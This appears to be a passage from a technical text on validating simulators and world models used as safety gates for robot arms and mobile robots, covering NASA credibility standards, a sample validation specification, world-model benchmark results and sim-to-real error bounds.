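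If the gate also requires a signal from a working light barrier, it has a direct observation of the bench, which could justify lowering the evaluator's influence to "moderate". A hazard of severe injury would then move from red to yellow. It would return to red if the team later removed the barrier because the evaluator had performed well.

The matrix doesn't account for how often a decision recurs. This matters little when an engineer uses a simulation to approve one bridge or one launch, but the arm's evaluator makes two decisions a second, or 57,600 in an eight-hour shift. An error rate that would be acceptable for a single decision may then lead to an injury within a week, so the acceptance criteria for a gate need a maximum error rate as well as a matrix colour.

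ASME's V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices, also combines influence and consequence and, according to the NASA handbook, adapts several of NASA's concepts. It starts from the model's context of use, a statement of the model's role and scope in answering a specific question. For the arm, an evaluator that warns an operator, who then decides, has a different context of use from one that decides alone. The second needs much stronger evidence, even if the software is identical. NASA similarly distinguishes a model's permissible uses, which its developers set on release, from the use that someone proposes later.

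### Grading the evidence

Once a team knows how critical its simulation is, NASA's standard has it grade the evidence on eleven factors, from level 0 (insufficient evidence) to level 4. Five concern how the team developed the simulator, and six concern a particular use of it. To see how a gating evaluator fares, suppose a team tuned its simulator on logs from the arm, compared it with 200 real reaches over a foam hand, and now wants to use it as a gate for the first time:

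| Factor | The team's evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| *Development* | | |
| Data pedigree | Formally documented logs with estimated measurement errors | 2 |
| Verification | Documented tests of every feature; most important errors within the specification | 2 |
| Validation | Good agreement on the real arm, but with a foam hand in place of a person | 2 |
| Technical review | An informal, favourable check by a colleague | 1 |
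| Process management | An approved procedure for roles, requirements and software versions | 2 |
| *Use* | | |
| Use assessment | A suitable type of model, but no earlier use as a gate | 1 |
| Input pedigree | Live camera estimates from a known source, with no stated error | 1 |
| Uncertainty | A list of error sources, described only in words | 1 |
| Robustness | Measured sensitivity to 2 of 12 inputs | 2 |
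| Technical review | None before the arm acts | 0 |
| Process management | Informal notes on roles, requirements and versions | 1 |

The evaluator scores worst on the factors that concern its use. These factors are meant for simulations where an analyst prepares the inputs and examines the results before anyone acts on them, but the evaluator has only a fraction of a second to allow or block an action. The team can raise these levels only by doing the analysis in advance for the whole validity domain or by building it into the software. For example, the cameras could report an error estimate with every hand position.

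NASA advises against combining the levels into one score, so good software tests can't make up for a missing review. Each project sets its own minimum levels, and the standard requires only that the team report the levels it reached and how far they fall short. An evaluator with the grades above could meet the standard and still be unfit to control the arm.

NASA's level 3 for validation is a reasonable threshold for the arm. It requires good agreement for all important outputs, measured on the real system in a representative environment, with tests that cover a significant part of the operating range. Level 4 requires measurements in the actual operating environment across the entire range. For this evaluator, that would include dangerous reaches past real people, which no team could ethically run. NASA also accepts comparison with a more detailed simulation, but only if that simulation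 has met the same level.

### A standard for readers of reports

NASA wrote its standard mainly for people who make decisions from simulation reports. Analysts may present results from a model used outside its permissible uses or validity domain if they attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and the possible consequences. They must also report the uncertainty or state clearly that no estimate is available. A manager can weigh such a warning and ask for more tests, but a gate compares a number with a threshold, so a written caveat has no effect unless a programmer has turned it into a rule. Outside the validity domain, the gate should withhold approval and trigger the fallback action.

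The standard is better suited to deciding whether to let the evaluator control the arm at all. People make that decision, usually once per software version, and they have time to read about uncertainty, known defects and dissenting opinions.

An earlier edition of NASA's standard for models and simulations excluded simulations like this one. NASA's software engineering handbook quotes it as not applying to models "embedded in control software". NASA left the technical checks on embedded models to its software rules, but still asked for documentation of any verification and validation done, or a statement that there had been none. The 2024 edition dropped this exclusion. NASA now describes the standard as generally applicable to all its models and simulations, though it acknowledges that it had mainly design, manufacturing and flight operations in mind. NASA's 2026 handbook highly recommends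 the standard for models used in "critical decisions or functions", and notes that flight software may contain embedded models and that the software rules don't cover the credibility of a simulation's results. But "applicable" means only that the standard is relevant. A project has to follow it only if an official directive says so.

The 2026 handbook also adds guidance on AI models, which it treats much like other statistical models. A team should test such a model on data that it kept out of training, and show that the training data:

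- are plentiful enough to fit the model's parameters with the necessary confidence
- include abnormal situations as well as normal ones
- don't contain coincidental patterns that the model could mistake for real ones
- aren't so clean that the model fails on noisy real inputs.

By this measure, the training data for the bag of sweets was only partly adequate, because it included deliberate spills but apparently no stiff bags.

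NASA's grading is also a problem for world models because a simulation can't score above level 1 in validation unless its underlying concept is sound, however well its predictions match the data. That is harder to judge for a world model than for a physics simulator, whose equations reviewers can examine, but they can at least check whether the world model's inputs contain the necessary information. For example, a world model that receives only images of the closed gripper and the outside of an opaque mug can't reliably predict a spill, no matter how many recordings it is trained on, because the images don't show how full the mug is.

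### Rules for virtual vehicle tests, and a criticism

Makers of automated vehicles submit simulated tests as safety evidence. UNECE, the UN body that harmonises vehicle rules, has published guidelines for judging such evidence. Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, also accepts some simulated tests. In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles includes rules on the credibility of simulation tools. According to Barbedienne and colleagues, these rules concern the experience of the manufacturer's team, the proof it provides and the traceability of its documents. They consider the rules a useful baseline, but general, qualitative and aimed at certification.

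These rules cover simulations that run before a vehicle goes on sale. A simulation that is too optimistic fails to expose faults that occur in reality, which creates what Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence. Regulators can compare the simulation with track tests before anyone drives the car. But when a robot's evaluator is too optimistic, it approves an action it should reject, and the arm moves immediately. The requirements for competent teams and traceable evidence also apply to robots, but they don't specify what a gate should do when a particular prediction is unreliable.

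Barbedienne and colleagues compare five approaches to credibility, including NASA's standard, the EU regulation and a questionnaire from their own institute, IRT SystemX. They object that all five rely largely on what developers report about their own work, with few means of checking it independently. This weakness is greatest when a supplier delivers a compiled model, because its contents are hidden. They also object that all five suit single models and offer no systematic way to judge an assembly of models.

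NASA's documents answer part of this. In the 2024 standard, level 3 for technical review requires independent reviewers, and level 4 requires them to reproduce the results. But NASA doesn't make these reviews compulsory, so a project can choose a lower threshold and rely on its own account. The handbook partly answers the objection about assemblies by advising teams to assess the linked whole after its parts. But it gives no formula for deriving the whole's credibility from that of its parts, so the team has to test the whole against reality.

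Barbedienne and colleagues note that car makers often lack data for such a test, particularly early in a design. The arm's team can get data more easily because the arm already exists and can perform the reaches. The team is more likely to lack data for a bought-in component, such as hand-tracking software whose maker publishes an accuracy figure without the data behind it. In that case, the team can measure the accuracy at its own bench.

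### A sample specification for the arm

A validation specification sets the evaluator's intended use, its validity domain, the quantities to compare, the tolerated errors and the required evidence before testing starts. The example below uses invented figures.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Use | The evaluator alone decides whether the arm may perform a reach of up to two seconds. One adult sits at the bench with both hands on pressure pads. Lifting a hand stops the arm. |
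| Definition of harm | A moving part of the arm comes within 10 cm of the person. |
| Validity domain | Speeds up to 0.5 m/s and loads up to 0.5 kg, including both maximums together; normal room lighting; bare or gloved hands; light or dark sleeves; no hot, sharp or open loads. |
| Approval rule | Predicted clearance of at least 18 cm, with all conditions inside the validity domain. |

The tolerances for the individual links come from the 8 cm between the approval rule and the definition of harm:

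| Quantity compared | Tolerated error | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the person | 2 cm | Camera estimates against a separate motion-capture system, for every combination of lighting, gloves and sleeves |
| Path of the arm | 2 cm | Simulated and measured paths, including the heaviest load at the highest speed |
| Start time of the motion | 0.04 s, or 2 cm at full speed | Time stamps from the camera image to the first movement, with the computer under full load |
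| Clearance lost after a hand lifts from its pad | 2 cm before the arm stands still | Stopping tests with a foam hand that rises as fast as volunteers lift theirs beside a stationary arm |
| Verdict of the whole evaluator | At most 1 approved reach in 10,000 brings the moving arm within 10 cm | Enough real reaches over foam hands to support that rate, with reviewers outside the team repeating a sample |

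The four link errors total at most 8 cm, even if they all point the same way, so the rule doesn't assume they are independent. The 0.04 seconds is the timing error permitted after the simulator has allowed for the expected delay and started its run from where the arm will be when the command arrives. It would be unrealistic as a total delay.

The team added the pressure pads because the original evaluator couldn't have met any such specification. It assumed that the hand would stay still for two seconds, but a person can move a hand 30 cm in half a second. The team narrowed the evaluator's use instead of looking for a better model of hand movement. It also excluded hot and open loads, because a rule about distance can't detect a spill. Under this specification, the arm can bring the person a closed, lukewarm bottle. Before the arm may bring tea, the team has to add spills to the definition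 of harm and validate a model that predicts them.

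## How are the simulator's predictions compared with the real robot?

The arm's specification allows its simulated path to differ from the real one by at most 2 cm. To check this, engineers simulate motions that weren't used to tune the simulator, run the same motions on the real arm, and measure the difference between the paths. Testing on motions used for tuning could make the simulator look more accurate than it is on new ones.

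### A validation experiment, step by step

Nobody can read every property of an arm off a drawing. How stiffly a joint follows its commands, for example, depends on the motor, the gears and wear. Engineers therefore begin by fitting the simulator's parameters to recorded motions. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, did this for SIMPLER, a set of simulated workspaces for two common robots. They sent the commands from real recordings to the simulated arm and searched for the stiffness p and damping d that minimise

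L(p, d) = (1/T) Σ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖ + (1/T) Σ θᵢ

Here xᵢ and xᵢ′ are the real and simulated positions of the gripper at step i, θᵢ measures the difference in its orientation, and T is the number of steps.

A small L means only that the parameters fit those recordings, because a wrong stiffness may be compensating for a wrong gripper weight. The team therefore freezes the parameters, camera calibration and software version, and tests them on new runs.

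The test runs must be separate motions from those used to fit the simulator, because successive moments of one reach are almost identical. If the team splits a recording at random, near-copies of the fitting data end up in the test. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for video world models from real robot recordings and kept whole episodes apart, including their object layouts and starting states. The arm's team could also hold out a full day of runs to check whether the predictions stay accurate if the cameras shift or the joints warm up.

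For each new run, the simulator receives the measured starting state and the commands, and predicts the rest of the run. Measuring the starting state with a motion-capture system lets the test isolate how well the simulator models the arm's dynamics. The test should also be run with the starting state measured by the arm's own cameras, as it will be in use. The difference between the two results shows how much of the error comes from the cameras.

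The team then sorts the errors by horizon and condition. These invented figures give the largest error in 20 runs, in centimetres:

| Condition | After 0.5 s | After 1 s | After 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty gripper, 0.3 m/s | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Empty gripper, 0.5 m/s | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 kg load, 0.3 m/s | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 kg load, 0.5 m/s | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

The four errors at two seconds average 1.5 cm, which is within the tolerance. But the error is 3.1 cm with the heaviest load at the highest speed, so the simulator fails in a condition that the specification includes. The team can narrow the validity domain or improve the model. If the team refits the parameters to these runs, it will need new runs for the next test.

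The real arm doesn't repeat a motion exactly. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of variation in *WorldFailBench* by running their reference environment a second time from the same starting scenes and scoring the second run against the first. If the arm's end points scatter by 0.4 cm when it repeats a reach, a simulator that predicts a single path can't be expected to predict them much more closely than that.

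So far the simulator has replayed fixed commands. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) distinguishes this from closed-loop execution, in which the controller reacts to what the simulator predicts. In a closed loop, a small error in the hand's predicted position can make the controller choose a different command, causing the simulated and real runs to diverge. Replay is better for finding faults in the dynamics. But the consequence engine simulates a copy of the controller, so an evaluator like it also needs a closed-loop test.

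When a world model predicts video, a person or program has to judge whether the video shows a failure, and that judgment also needs to be checked. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes testing its automatic judge on 48 real robot episodes that people had already labelled. Without such a test, a team can't tell whether an error came from the predicted video or from the judge.

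### Why contact, friction and people need their own tests

When an arm moves through free air, a small change in its command causes a small change in its path, but near an object the same change can determine whether the arm makes contact. If the gripper passes 2 mm above the mug, the mug stays where it is, but if it passes slightly lower, it may knock the mug over. A simulator that is accurate to 3 mm can therefore predict the gripper's path closely and still be wrong about whether the mug falls. The average error over the whole reach would barely reflect this mistake, because the gripper touches nothing for most of the reach. Contact tests should record whether the gripper touched the object, how hard, and where the object ended up.

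Learned simulators have particular trouble predicting how objects respond to the robot. The model in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) reproduced the movements of robot arms closely, but realistic interaction with objects remained difficult. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) shows a world model predicting that a cup would stay in mid-air after the gripper had opened. After further training on deliberately altered actions, the model predicted that the cup would fall.

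Friction needs a separate test because motion through free air contains no information about it. If the arm nudges a mug to speed v, the mug slides a distance of about

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.5 m/s and μ = 0.3, the mug slides 4.2 cm. On a wet bench with μ = 0.2, it slides 6.4 cm, which matters if the edge is 5 cm away. No number of reaches with an empty gripper would reveal the difference. The team has to slide the actual objects across the actual bench, both dry and wet.

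People vary more than benches do, and they react to the robot. A team that fits a model of hand movement to ten volunteers should test it on other people, because a model that had learned only those ten people's habits could still do well on new recordings of them. The model can't predict exactly where a hand will be in half a second, but it can predict a region, and the team can count how often real hands leave that region. To record reactions without risking injury, the team could seat volunteers beside a moving arm with a transparent screen in between, though they may flinch less than they would without the screen.

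The corridor experiment avoided this problem by using robots in place of people. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner cite earlier research that used simple rules to describe pedestrians on a pavement and crowds in a panic. They call their robots a starting point and say later work should use better models of people. Rules for where pedestrians walk would be little help in predicting how a hand moves on a bench.

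### Three levels of agreement

A simulator can agree with reality at different levels, and each supports a different use:

| Level | What the team compares | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Predicted and measured positions at each moment | Statements about distances, within the tested conditions and horizon |
| Verdict | The simulated "safe" or "unsafe" with what happened in the matching real run | An estimate of how often the evaluator wrongly approves or refuses actions like those tested |
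| Average outcome | Rates over many runs, or the ranking of several controllers | A choice of which controller to try next on the real robot |

Good agreement at one level doesn't guarantee it at another. If the simulator predicts a clearance of 10.5 cm and the real clearance is 9.8 cm, the error is only 0.7 cm, but the simulator has passed an action that breaks the 10 cm rule. If it predicts 40 cm and the real clearance is 30 cm, the verdict is right despite the 10 cm error. Ma and colleagues account for this in their four-point scale for generated videos, where a video with the right outcome but visible distortions scores 2, and a stable, convincing video with the wrong outcome scores 1.

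Only a comparison of verdicts tests whether the evaluator approves and refuses the right actions. The team has to run refused actions on the real robot as well as approved ones, because otherwise it can't learn which refusals were unnecessary. A foam hand, for instance, can stand in for a person's hand in these runs. Actions close to the safety limit are the most informative. The number of runs needed depends on the error rate the team wants to rule out.

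Agreement on averages can look perfect while the individual verdicts are almost worthless. Suppose a team tests three controllers with 20 reaches each, on the real arm and in simulation:

| Controller | Unsafe on the real arm | Unsafe in simulation | Same reach unsafe in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 |
| B | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 1 |
| C | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 |

The simulated rates equal the real ones, so the ranking is correct, the correlation is 1 and the average error is zero. But the simulator identified only 4 of the 15 reaches that were unsafe on the real arm. A gate based on it would have approved the other 11 and refused 11 safe reaches. Of the 45 reaches it would have approved, 24% were unsafe, compared with 25% of all 60, so the gate would have made almost no difference. Picking 2, 5 and 8 reaches at random would have caught between 4 and 5 of the unsafe ones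 on average.

A team could easily build a simulation that reproduces how often each controller comes too close, but not on which reaches. This would happen if the team placed the simulated hand at random, with a realistic spread, instead of at the position measured before each reach.

### What studies of policy evaluation report

Researchers want to compare policies, the learned controllers that run robots, without running each one hundreds of times on hardware. Most of their evidence about simulators therefore concerns averages. Li and colleagues say that SIMPLER should preserve the relative performance of policies but need not reproduce their behaviour exactly, and that it isn't meant to replace real tests. They report a strong correlation between simulated and real results over about 1,500 episodes.

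They used two measures. The Pearson correlation r shows how closely simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. It can be 1 even if the simulator halves every rate. It also depends on which policies the researchers choose, because when all of them perform about equally well, a little noise can change r a lot. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

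MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[simulation and reality order i and j differently]

N is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and the bracket is 1 if the two orders differ and 0 if they don't. The formula finds the worst misordering for each policy and averages these values. Swapping two policies with real success rates of 20% and 80% therefore raises the average much more than swapping two at 50% and 51%.

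Several studies from 2025 and 2026 apply such measures to video world models. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* tested the world model HF-WM on 90 real sessions for each of six policies. HF-WM generated a video from each session's first image and recorded actions, and the language model GPT-5 judged the videos. *Physical Canvas* (2026) also used real robots as the reference, with three policies on four tasks.

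Other studies compared the predictions with a conventional simulator instead of a real robot. *RoboScape* (2025) covers successive training stages of one policy, *PrimeSim* (2026) covers eight policies of clearly different ability, and *DreamTrue* (2026) covers 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. Zhang and colleagues used seven world models to compare five policies within each of 20 tasks.

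| Study | Reference | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robots | r = 0.983 |
| *Physical Canvas* | Real robots | r = 0.885 (0.602 before an addition to the model's training) |
| *RoboScape* | Simulator | r = 0.953 |
| *PrimeSim* | Simulator | r = 0.99 |
| *DreamTrue* | Simulator | rank correlation 0.937 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulator | r = 0.597 for the best model, −0.307 to 0.260 for the others |

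Comparing predictions with another simulator doesn't show whether that simulator agrees with any real robot. HF-WM's result is more relevant here. Its predicted success rates differed from the real ones by 2.41 percentage points on average, or about two sessions in 90. Its MMRV was 0.002, all from one near-tie. But as with controllers A, B and C, even identical success rates wouldn't show how often the predicted and real outcomes of individual sessions agree.

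The low correlations that Zhang and colleagues found aren't due to chance variation, since the reference simulator correlated with itself at 0.942. They are probably partly due to comparing policies within one task at a time. *H2RBench* (2026) instead computes its correlation over 16 pairs of method and task. Pooling tasks this way raises the correlation if the simulator shows which tasks are harder, even if it can't distinguish the policies. A wide spread of ability among the policies also raises it, and those in *PrimeSim* ranged from 29.3% to 85.0% success. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits a flaw in the model.

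World models often make robots look more successful than they are. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks easier than they were on the real robot, although each policy had only five real runs per task. The baseline model in *DreamTrue* showed objects successfully picked up when the grasp had failed. According to the line fitted to its predicted and real success rates, a policy that truly succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. World models can also underrate a policy. A comparison model in *PrimeSim* scored the best policy 18.3 points too low.

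Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call the first tendency optimism bias and define it as the share of failing actions for which the model predicts success. If failure means harm, this is the share of unsafe actions that the evaluator would wrongly approve. They changed successful actions in ways that should make them fail, such as weakening the grip or releasing the object too early, and found the bias widespread across 12 model configurations. They suggest that the bias arises because most recordings in the training data show successes.

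A gate also has to detect when a small change makes a safe action unsafe. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this with 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes, chosen because a policy's success rate in the reference simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points between the two. They re-estimated the rates with fresh runs so that pairs selected because of chance differences wouldn't bias the result. The seven world models understated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. The study measured task failures, not injuries, but an evaluator that understated differences in this way near a safety limit would approve unsafe actions.

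HF-WM's developers also used it to choose actions, which is closer to an evaluator's job than ranking policies. At each decision, a policy proposed four short action sequences, HF-WM predicted their results, and a separate scoring model picked the best. After HF-WM was adapted to a simulated set of 90 tasks, this method raised the policy's success rate on them from 27.8% to 30.0%. The high correlation across policies therefore didn't translate into a comparable benefit when choosing single actions. The gain may have been small because HF-WM predicted poorly, because the scoring model chose badly, or because all four proposals were bad.

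### Six small robots, tracked for 489 seconds

For the corridor experiment, Blum and colleagues measured both the simulator's path errors and the final outcomes. They first calibrated the simulated motors and sensors to the real ones. Next, they let six small wheeled robots drive around a 2.2 by 1.8 m arena for 489 seconds, going straight and turning away from obstacles. A motion-capture system recorded the robots' paths while the simulator repeatedly predicted their movements over a range of horizons. The researchers then compared every prediction with the recorded path.

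They divided each accumulated error by the length of the real path. This made the shortest predictions look bad, which they identified as a numerical artefact of dividing small errors by tiny distances. For longer horizons, the median error grew linearly. They had expected the simulator's own inaccuracies to grow roughly with the square of time, so they looked for another cause.

The recorded paths didn't line up with the arena walls. Someone had placed the motion-capture system's calibration plate by hand, which left the system's coordinates rotated by about 3 degrees and slightly shifted. The simulator used the same coordinates, so its walls were in the wrong place relative to the robots. Over half the arena's length, a 3-degree rotation displaces a point by almost 6 cm, about a quarter of the 22 cm safety distance. Blum and colleagues conclude that this misalignment most probably caused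 the linear growth and far outweighed the simulator's own errors.

That explanation is plausible, but it rests on the shape of the error curve. Realigning the coordinates and repeating the comparison would have tested it directly. The experiment measures the combined error of the simulator and the tracking, so it doesn't show how accurate the simulator would be with correct coordinates. The combined error still matters, because a robot that relies on misaligned tracking will also act on misplaced walls. The engine's frequent new simulations limited the effect of this error, because its predictions became more accurate as another robot came closer.

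To compare outcomes, the researchers ran each of two controllers 54 times on real robots and 88 times in simulation. One controller only reacted to its sensors, and the other used the consequence engine. "Time in danger" is the share of a run in which another robot was within 22 cm. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the real and simulated averages were truly equal.

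| Measure | Engine | Real | Simulated | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in danger | Off | 25.2% | 22.3% | 0.30 |
| Time in danger | On | 2.05% | 0.35% | 0.001 |
| Run time | Off | 19.6 s | 25.3 s | < 0.001 |
| Run time | On | 31.6 s | 35.8 s | 0.006 |
| Distance covered | Off | 1.93 m | 1.93 m | 0.99 |
| Distance covered | On | 2.65 m | 2.45 m | 0.02 |

The simulation ranked the controllers correctly. The engine made the robot much safer but slower, both in simulation and in reality. This supports using this simulator to choose which of the two controllers to test on the real robot.

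Without the engine, the difference in time in danger between the simulated and real robots wasn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two values are equal. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +8 percentage points for the difference, so the real robots could have been in danger noticeably more often. The simulated robot also took 29% longer to cover the same distance, an error that a team comparing only time in danger would have missed.

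With the engine, the real robot spent about six times as much of its run in danger as the simulated one. The engine reduced time in danger by a factor of 64 in simulation, but by a factor of 12 on real robots. Blum and colleagues explain that the simulated result is too favourable because the engine predicted the simulated robots' movements using the same simulator that moved them, so there was no simulation gap. The simulated figure of 0.35% therefore shows how well the engine works when its model is essentially perfect, and isn't a forecast for real robots. A blog post by Winfield, also titled *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, gives the average with the engine as zero, which is close to the simulated figure but not to the real one.

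The researchers also excluded some simulated runs. In 10–20% of the fully simulated experiments, a robot got stuck on a wall or, rarely, on another robot, probably because its virtual distance sensor responded too weakly. They couldn't correct this without spoiling the robots' paths elsewhere, so they discarded these runs. They believed that discarding them didn't affect the statistics, and that noise in real motors and measurements prevented the problem on real robots. Still, someone who saw only the remaining runs would think the simulator handled contact better than it did.

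The real trials are good evidence that the engine helped these robots in this corridor, but the conditions were favourable. External tracking was precise, and the engine had exact information about the other robots' control software. The results also don't show how often a "safe" verdict was wrong, because a robot might have entered the danger zone either after a false approval or because every available action was dangerous. To separate these cases, the researchers would have had to record each verdict and let the robot finish the approved action. In normal operation, the robot often changed course before anyone could check a ten-second prediction.

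## Can a measured simulation error be turned into a safety margin?

If engineers can show how large the simulator's error gets, the evaluator can subtract that amount from every clearance it predicts and approve an action only if enough clearance is left. The arm's specification instead fixed the margin at 8 cm and required tests to show that the errors stay within it. A margin derived from measurements can be smaller where the simulator is more accurate.

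Suppose a wheeled robot drives past a long bench where people are sitting, and must stay at least 0.15 m away from them. The simulator predicts a clearance of 0.30 m along the whole bench. Its error is at most 0.02 m at the start, because the cameras don't locate people perfectly, and the bound grows by 0.05 m per second. After t seconds it is

b(t) = 0.02 + 0.05t

| Horizon | Error bound | Clearance left | Verdict |
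|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.07 m | 0.23 m | approve |
| 2 s | 0.12 m | 0.18 m | approve |
| 4 s | 0.22 m | 0.08 m | refuse |

The evaluator's verdict changes at 2.6 seconds, although the robot would drive the same path either way. The robot can still drive past the whole bench if the evaluator approves two seconds of motion at a time, as long as the robot can always stop safely within the stretch already approved.

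The error bound is hard to justify. The largest error in 20 test runs isn't a bound, because the next run may have a larger one. Linear error growth is also an assumption. If errors grow with the square of time, as the researchers in the corridor experiment had expected, a line fitted to the first two seconds would be far too low at four seconds.

### Sampling the error

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the error of a very simple simulator on two kinds of real robot. The simulator treats each robot as a point that drives forward and turns. The researchers sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its state one simulator step later with the prediction. After N trials, they took the largest difference, Λ, as the bound. For any small share ε, they could then state that

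P(new error ≤ Λ) ≥ 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N

An error is "large" here if it is among the worst 0.5% of all possible errors. A random trial has a 0.995 probability of not producing a large error, so the probability that 600 independent trials produce none is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that at least one of the 600 trials produced a large error, and that at most 0.5% of new errors will exceed the largest one recorded. This reasoning works for any robot and any distribution of errors, but the trials must be independent and the new cases must come from the same distribution.

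The first robots were small wheeled ones in the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory at Georgia Tech. From 600 trials, the researchers obtained an error bound of Λ = 0.198, which was above the error in 99.5% of all 2,400 trials they recorded. The bound combines position in metres with heading in radians, so it can't be read as 20 cm. These robots drive at most 0.2 m/s and cover less than a centimetre in a step of 0.033 seconds, so most of the 0.198 is probably heading error. A team that wants a margin in centimetres has to bound the position error separately. The second robot was a four-legged walking robot. With only 100 trials, the same formula gives a bound that covers 97% of new errors at 95% confidence.

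The next step adds the measured error to the simulator as a disturbance d:

x̃ⱼ₊₁ = f̂(x̃ⱼ, uⱼ) + dⱼ, with ‖dⱼ‖ ≤ Λ

Here f̂ is the original simulator, x̃ is the simulated state and u is the command. Akella and his colleagues tested candidate controllers in this noisier simulator on random obstacle courses until they found one for each robot that would succeed on at least 99% of them, at 95% confidence. They then ran these controllers on the hardware without further tuning. The wheeled robots completed all 40 runs among fixed obstacles and three moving robots, and the quadruped completed all 10 among fixed obstacles. These results are encouraging, but by the same formula, ten successes in ten runs only rule out failure rates above about 26%.

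The guarantee for Λ covers a single step, which lasts 0.1 seconds for the quadruped. A two-second prediction has 20 steps. If each step exceeds the bound 3% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%.

The simulated disturbance is also milder than some real errors, because the simulator draws a new one at random for every step. If each disturbance can push the robot up to 1 cm sideways, the pushes mostly cancel over 20 steps, and the robot typically ends up 2 or 3 cm off course. A real robot with one weak leg might drift 1 cm to the left at every step, which stays within the bound but leaves the robot 20 cm off course.

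Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, avoid both problems by comparing whole runs. They give each run a score, such as its smallest clearance, and use the relation

worst real score ≥ worst simulated score − largest difference between real and simulated scores

The bench calculation has this form, with 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18 m at two seconds. The two quantities on the right come from Bayesian optimisation, a search that chooses each new test condition based on the results so far. This directs the costly hardware runs towards the conditions that could be worst. If each of the two searches gives a valid bound with 95% probability, the result holds with at least 90% probability.

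The search relies on an assumed limit on how sharply the score can change between similar conditions. This assumption is reasonable for walking across open ground but doubtful near contact, where tiny differences can change the outcome. The scores are also averages over repeated runs in one condition, so a single run can score worse than the bound.

### Letting the bound vary

A single bound has to cover the worst condition. In the arm's invented test results, that was the heaviest load at the highest speed, where the error was 3.1 cm. If the evaluator always subtracts 3.1 cm, it will reject some slow reaches that are safe. With a bound that depends on load and speed, it could subtract only 0.6 cm when the gripper is slow and empty.

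Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compute such a bound as a function γ of the state x and the command u. They compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator whose sensors and motors behave partly at random. For each component of the state, they require

| average next state in the simulator − next state in the model | ≤ γ(x, u)

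They sample states densely enough that every possible state is close to a sample, and simulate every allowed command from each sample many times (1,000 times in their first test case). An optimiser then finds the lowest function of a chosen form that stays above all the measured differences. Finally, they raise this function to account for the states between samples and the limited number of repeats.

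The guarantee requires known limits on how much the simulator's results scatter and how quickly they change from one state to the next. The researchers estimated both limits from data and, to be cautious, multiplied the scatter estimate by about ten. The limit on how quickly results change would be hard to justify near contact, for the same reason as before.

In their first test, a small wheeled robot called the TurtleBot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller based on their earlier method, which ignored the simulator's randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new controller collided in none, with a stated guarantee of 95.95%. In the second test, a simulated pendulum had to stay within a permitted range. The new controller kept it there on average, with a guarantee of 93.8%, but the earlier one didn't.

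These guarantees apply to the average path, which is a poor basis for a safety margin because a robot whose clearance averages 18 cm may still hit someone in one run out of ten. The TurtleBot's bound also stayed at about 11 cm per step regardless of the robot's position or speed, although the robot can travel only 1 cm in a 0.01-second step. Entering the paper's listed constants into its own formula gives about 2 cm, so the published bound may be too large by mistake.

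Neither case involved a real robot. The method measures the gap between a model and a simulator, so the result applies to hardware only if the simulator is already close to reality. Sangeerth and colleagues say they plan to use real data in future. This would be laborious because someone would have to return the robot to the same state hundreds of times for every command.

### Enlarging the model until it contains the recordings

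In reachset conformance, which Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich introduced with a co-author in 2012, the model predicts a set of possible outcomes instead of a single path. This reachable set contains every output the model could produce, given the uncertainty that engineers have built into it. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, call a model conformant if, in every test case m and at every time t, the measured output lies inside the predicted set:

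yₘ(t) ∈ R⁽ᵐ⁾(t)

An action passes if its reachable set never touches the harmful set. An enormous reachable set would easily contain all the recordings, but it would overlap with some hazard in almost every situation, so almost no action would pass. The engineers therefore look for the smallest sets that still contain all the recordings.

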